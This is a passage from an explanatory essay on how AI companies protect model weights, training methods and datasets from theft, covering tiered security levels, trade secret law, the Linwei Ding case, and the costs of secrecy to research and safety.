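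| Location | Code, documents, messages and people's memories | Servers | Servers, though much of it may also be on the public web |
| People who need access | Everyone who develops or applies it | Many use the model, but few need to read the file | Staff who collect, clean and process the data |
| Signs of theft | Often none | A very large transfer | A very large transfer, or planted entries that turn up elsewhere |
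| Usefulness to a thief | Can improve many future models, given enough compute and skill | Works at once, but becomes outdated | Useful for training, given a method and compute |
| Independent discovery | Possible | An outsider can train an equally good model, but won't get the same numbers | Outsiders can collect the public part, but not private records |

A description of a method is much smaller than a file of model weights, so it can be copied out much faster. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte file takes about 116 days to copy, while a five-kilobyte description, around 800 words, takes a twentieth of a second. A company can therefore limit outgoing traffic enough to make the theft of weights slow enough to notice. Making the description take 116 days would require limiting the connection to one byte every 33 minutes, which is too slow for anyone to work over.

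Weights are also easier to protect because people can use a model without being able to copy it. RAND points out that most uses don't require unrestricted access to the whole file, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that accepts questions and returns only answers. Methods can't be protected this way because researchers need to know what a training technique is to improve it, and engineers need the details to make it run faster.

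Datasets vary the most in how easy they are to protect. Companies scrape much of their training data from public websites or buy it from suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Somebody else could collect most of the same pages, although the choice of which ones to keep may be a valuable method. But an outsider could not rediscover private records, such as a company's conversations with its customers, through research, just as no model could have recovered NSA's seeds if they had been generated by rolling dice.

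### What the security levels would demand of researchers

The study defines five security levels, each intended to stop a more capable attacker:

| Level | Attackers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders with fewer resources but better access | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
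| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years, up to $1 billion |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, such as encryption and training. Level 2 also includes sharing sensitive research only with people who need it, which is an informal kind of compartmentalization.

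From level 3 upwards, the rules would affect researchers' daily work. They could not use their own devices for AI research or plug in portable drives. The company would label documents by sensitivity, restrict copying and screenshots, and randomly check desks and devices. Software would monitor each employee and report behaviour unusual for that person. Each group of sensitive insights would become a formal compartment with a code name, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement.

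At level 4, phones would stay outside secure areas, and guards could search people as they left. Researchers could work remotely only from a few approved offices, and would need permission to travel abroad. They would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, and let the company review papers or blog posts about sensitive work. A security team would look for warning signs in door records, travel, meetings and communications. Developers working with sensitive insights could not use another company's AI coding assistant over the internet. Even an in-house assistant with access to all of the company's code may suggest something from a compartment that its user isn't allowed to see.

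At level 5, all work on the most sensitive insights would take place at isolated sites, and some staff might have to live there. Researchers would need a government security clearance or an equivalent. They would belong to a single compartment and could not discuss their work outside it, even in private conversation.

The study illustrates this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of training data. Without any security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, Chen asks her manager and gets a summary. At level 3, someone authorised to see the recipe writes a version without the sensitive details, and a monitoring system records the transfer. At level 4, two people have to approve it, and software tracks any document that Chen bases on it. At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She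 sends her request through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical content, and the answer comes back on a storage device, supervised by two people.

A thief who got into Chen's account would learn less at each level, but Chen would also learn less. A real researcher would probably have follow-up questions, and at level 5 each question would have to go through the same process.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and on the need for compartments, but disagreed about the most disruptive measures. Those with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered shielded rooms and similar physical protection essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these were worth the money. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, neither side denied the threat or the cost of strong security. They differed over whether a company's insights were valuable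 enough to justify that cost.

### Job changes and trade secret law

When a researcher joins a competitor, the old employer can take back the laptop but not what the researcher has learned. Many researchers do not know which parts of their knowledge are secret. What everyone at one company considers common sense may be unknown at another.

Companies also recruit competitors' staff deliberately. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that ByteDance had reportedly emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. He had heard this from friends, so the evidence is weak, but the claim is plausible because recruiters can find people to contact in a technical paper's author list.

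In the US, a company can sue a former employee who takes confidential files or reveals a specific secret, and a court can order the new employer to stop using the secret. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. But the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 doesn't let a federal judge stop someone from taking a new job. The judge can set conditions on the job only with evidence that the person threatens to misuse a secret, not just because they know it. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor.

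Employees are free to use their general skills and experience in a new job, but it is often hard to say where these end and a trade secret begins. Knowledge of what doesn't work is especially hard to classify. An engineer who has watched three approaches fail can save a new employer months by arguing for a fourth. The engineer need not mention the old company, and may not even be thinking of it. A court would find it very hard to distinguish this from good judgement.

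Even where the law clearly applies, the old employer has to find out that its method was taken. It might see that a competitor's model has improved, but not why. The competitor may say that its own researchers found the technique, which may well be true, and independent discovery is legal. A lawsuit can also draw attention to the secret, as Jane Street's did.

### Prosecutions and counter-espionage

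In the best-known criminal case about AI secrets, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI technology in 2022 and 2023. According to Aschenbrenner, Google did not notice at the time, and Ding came under suspicion mainly because he started companies in China. A jury did not convict him until early 2026.

On 20 August, a federal judge upheld former Google engineer Ding's conviction for stealing trade secrets but acquitted him of espionage (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had meant to work with the Chinese government. The US government still treated the theft as a matter of foreign policy, and in October it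 sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing the conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

More than two years passed between Ding's copying of the files and the verdict. OpenAI had reasoning training to itself for at most about 17 months, so a method like that could have lost its value before a jury heard the case. Prosecution may still deter other people. But prosecutors could show a jury the files Ding took, and they would have had a much weaker case against someone who took only what he remembered.

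TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports a more recent case, in which OpenAI found a recording device in one of its San Francisco offices around 30 September. Prosecutors have charged one of its engineers with hiding the device. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), officials believe the aim was to record sensitive discussions of OpenAI's technology. No court has yet ruled on the charge. A study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, published ten weeks before OpenAI found the device, had added six new routes to the list, including recording devices inside the building.

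AI companies have begun to hire former counterintelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation from November. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

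A building with its own list of authorised people looks much like one of the compartments in level 3, though outsiders can't tell whether Meta follows the rest of that level's rules. The companies also worry about whom they hire. In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more such applications. It also warned that governments and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Careful hiring is especially important for protecting methods, because a new researcher will learn some of them legitimately in the first few weeks.

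### When a method is easier to keep, or weights are worse to lose

Some methods are too long for anyone to remember, such as the training pipelines Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention, which take tens of thousands of lines of code. Their length makes them harder to pass on in conversation but does little to prevent copying. A pipeline with 50,000 lines of 40 characters each is two megabytes and would take 20 seconds to copy at the speed used above.

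Hackers can't copy tacit knowledge from a server, so even with the complete code they may not know how to rescue a training run that starts to fail. But this knowledge leaves with the people who have it, as Harshaw's skill at growing crystals did, so a company that depends on it is very vulnerable to competitors recruiting its staff.

A stolen method, such as a training recipe, may also have little value to a thief who lacks the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. Using stolen weights requires much less. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, $78 million would generate more than 15 trillion tokens. Someone who steals the weights can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer has no way to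 monitor how the model is then used.

A stolen method stays useful longer than stolen model weights or datasets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Learning this technique before its publication would not have given someone a usable model, but they could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterward.

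Leaked weights, like leaked methods, cannot be taken back. A Meta language model leaked onto the internet in 2023, and the company could not recall the copies. But a developer whose weights leak can train a better model, and the thief won't have the new weights. This is like changing a cipher key, though very expensive. If the developer's methods have also leaked, the thief can use them to build a better model too.

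A weights file also reveals some of the methods behind it. RAND notes that a thief might work out a model's architecture from the structure of its weights. Anyone who obtained Astra's weights could probably tell whether it uses recurrent depth, which outsiders have not been able to confirm. The weights would reveal much less about how OpenAI chose the training data or scored the model's answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore advise companies to secure the weights first and then add further protection for methods. Developers of open-weight models reveal some of their methods with each release.

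Methods are usually harder to protect than weights, but if a model is dangerous enough in the wrong hands, one stolen copy may do more harm than any number of leaked training techniques.

### The case for locking down the labs

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that methods needed protection sooner than weights did. GPT-4 would soon be obsolete, so stealing it hardly mattered, but companies were already developing the techniques for much more powerful systems. He thought stealing these techniques could help China as much as having ten times as many computers, and predicted that American companies would leak the most important ones within 12 to 24 months.

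The tenfold figure assumes a long lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a tenfold advantage means being about 27 months ahead in every technique. Top companies might have such a lead if nothing leaked and nobody else discovered anything, but there is little evidence of such a lead so far.

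Aschenbrenner said that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, but that probably only dozens needed the details of any one of them. A company can use the survival formula to estimate how much it would gain by restricting access to those people. Suppose it cuts the number of insiders from 2,000 to 40, and each leaks at the rate of 0.002 a year used earlier. If leaks were the only danger, the median lifetime of a secret would rise from two months to almost nine years. In the crowded field from the same example, where outsiders rediscover methods at a rate of 0.5 a year, it would rise from just under two months to about 14 months. Even perfect security could not raise the median in that field beyond about 17 months.

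His prediction came half true. Seven months after his essays appeared, DeepSeek published a recipe for training reasoning models with reinforcement learning, one of the techniques he had in mind. But OpenAI itself said DeepSeek had found core ideas independently, so better security could probably have done little more than keep some hints out of the press.

Aschenbrenner's best evidence that secrecy can work was that trading firms such as Jane Street had kept their edge, even though people in the industry told him they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour. By then, Jane Street was already in court over a strategy that it said Millennium had obtained. Trading firms may keep their edge partly by finding new strategies faster than the old ones leak, as Renaissance seems to. That would be encouraging for AI companies, but it supports doing research quickly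 as much as it supports security.

### The costs to research, safety and outside scrutiny

Aschenbrenner accepted that strict security would slow companies down, perhaps by 10%. No company wants to slow down alone, but he argued that the country would be better off if they all did, because keeping a lead at 90% of full speed is better than working at full speed and having everything stolen.

That comparison assumes that everything leaks without strict security and nothing leaks with it. Suppose instead that half of a company's new techniques currently reach its rivals, so it keeps 50 of every 100 it discovers. If security slows discovery by 10%, the company discovers 90 and is better off as long as fewer than 40 reach rivals. If security slows discovery by 40%, it discovers 60 and is better off only if fewer than ten reach rivals, including any that rivals discover for themselves. Modest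 measures can therefore easily be worthwhile, but more severe ones are worthwhile only if the rate of rediscovery is very low. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much the severe measures would slow AI research.

He also argued that companies should tighten security gradually, because the government would eventually insist on it and a sudden change would do more damage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree. Secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange, so they suggest that companies that may need the highest levels start planning early. A company can plan without yet imposing the rules on its researchers.

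There are safety arguments both for and against secrecy. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would give developers time to make very powerful systems safe, but that they would have to rush if the lead were only one or two months. Stolen weights would also let a reckless group run a dangerous model without safeguards. These are good reasons for security, especially for weights.

But compartments can hide information from a company's own safety researchers. Dr. Chen knew what to ask, but someone investigating why a model deceives its users may not know which detail of its training is responsible, and would struggle to request a summary of it. Companies would also find it difficult to share safety methods while keeping other methods secret, because some methods improve both safety and capability. RLHF made models better behaved and much more useful, and developers elsewhere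 could adopt it because its inventors had published it.

The level 4 rules would also reduce outside scrutiny, because a company would review what its researchers published and monitor whom they talked to. The framework calls for whistleblower protection from level 2 onwards, but an employee whose messages are monitored may not trust that protection. Independent auditors could replace some of this scrutiny, as in Redwood Research's proposal for reporting the depth of a model's hidden computation. However, they would mostly check what they had agreed in advance to look at, whereas anyone can find a mistake in a published paper.

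Aschenbrenner's main historical example illustrates the last point. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could slow neutrons without absorbing too many of them, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret after repeated appeals from his colleague Leo Szilard. The following year the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement incorrectly and concluded that graphite would not work. He had no published figure to check his own against, so he did not discover the error, and the German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain.

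Historians disagree about how much this mistake held Germany back, and the wider silence about fission also alerted Flyorov to the American project. Still, it is a good example of secrecy harming an opponent by leaving a wrong number uncorrected. A company that keeps its own measurements secret risks leaving its own errors uncorrected in the same way.
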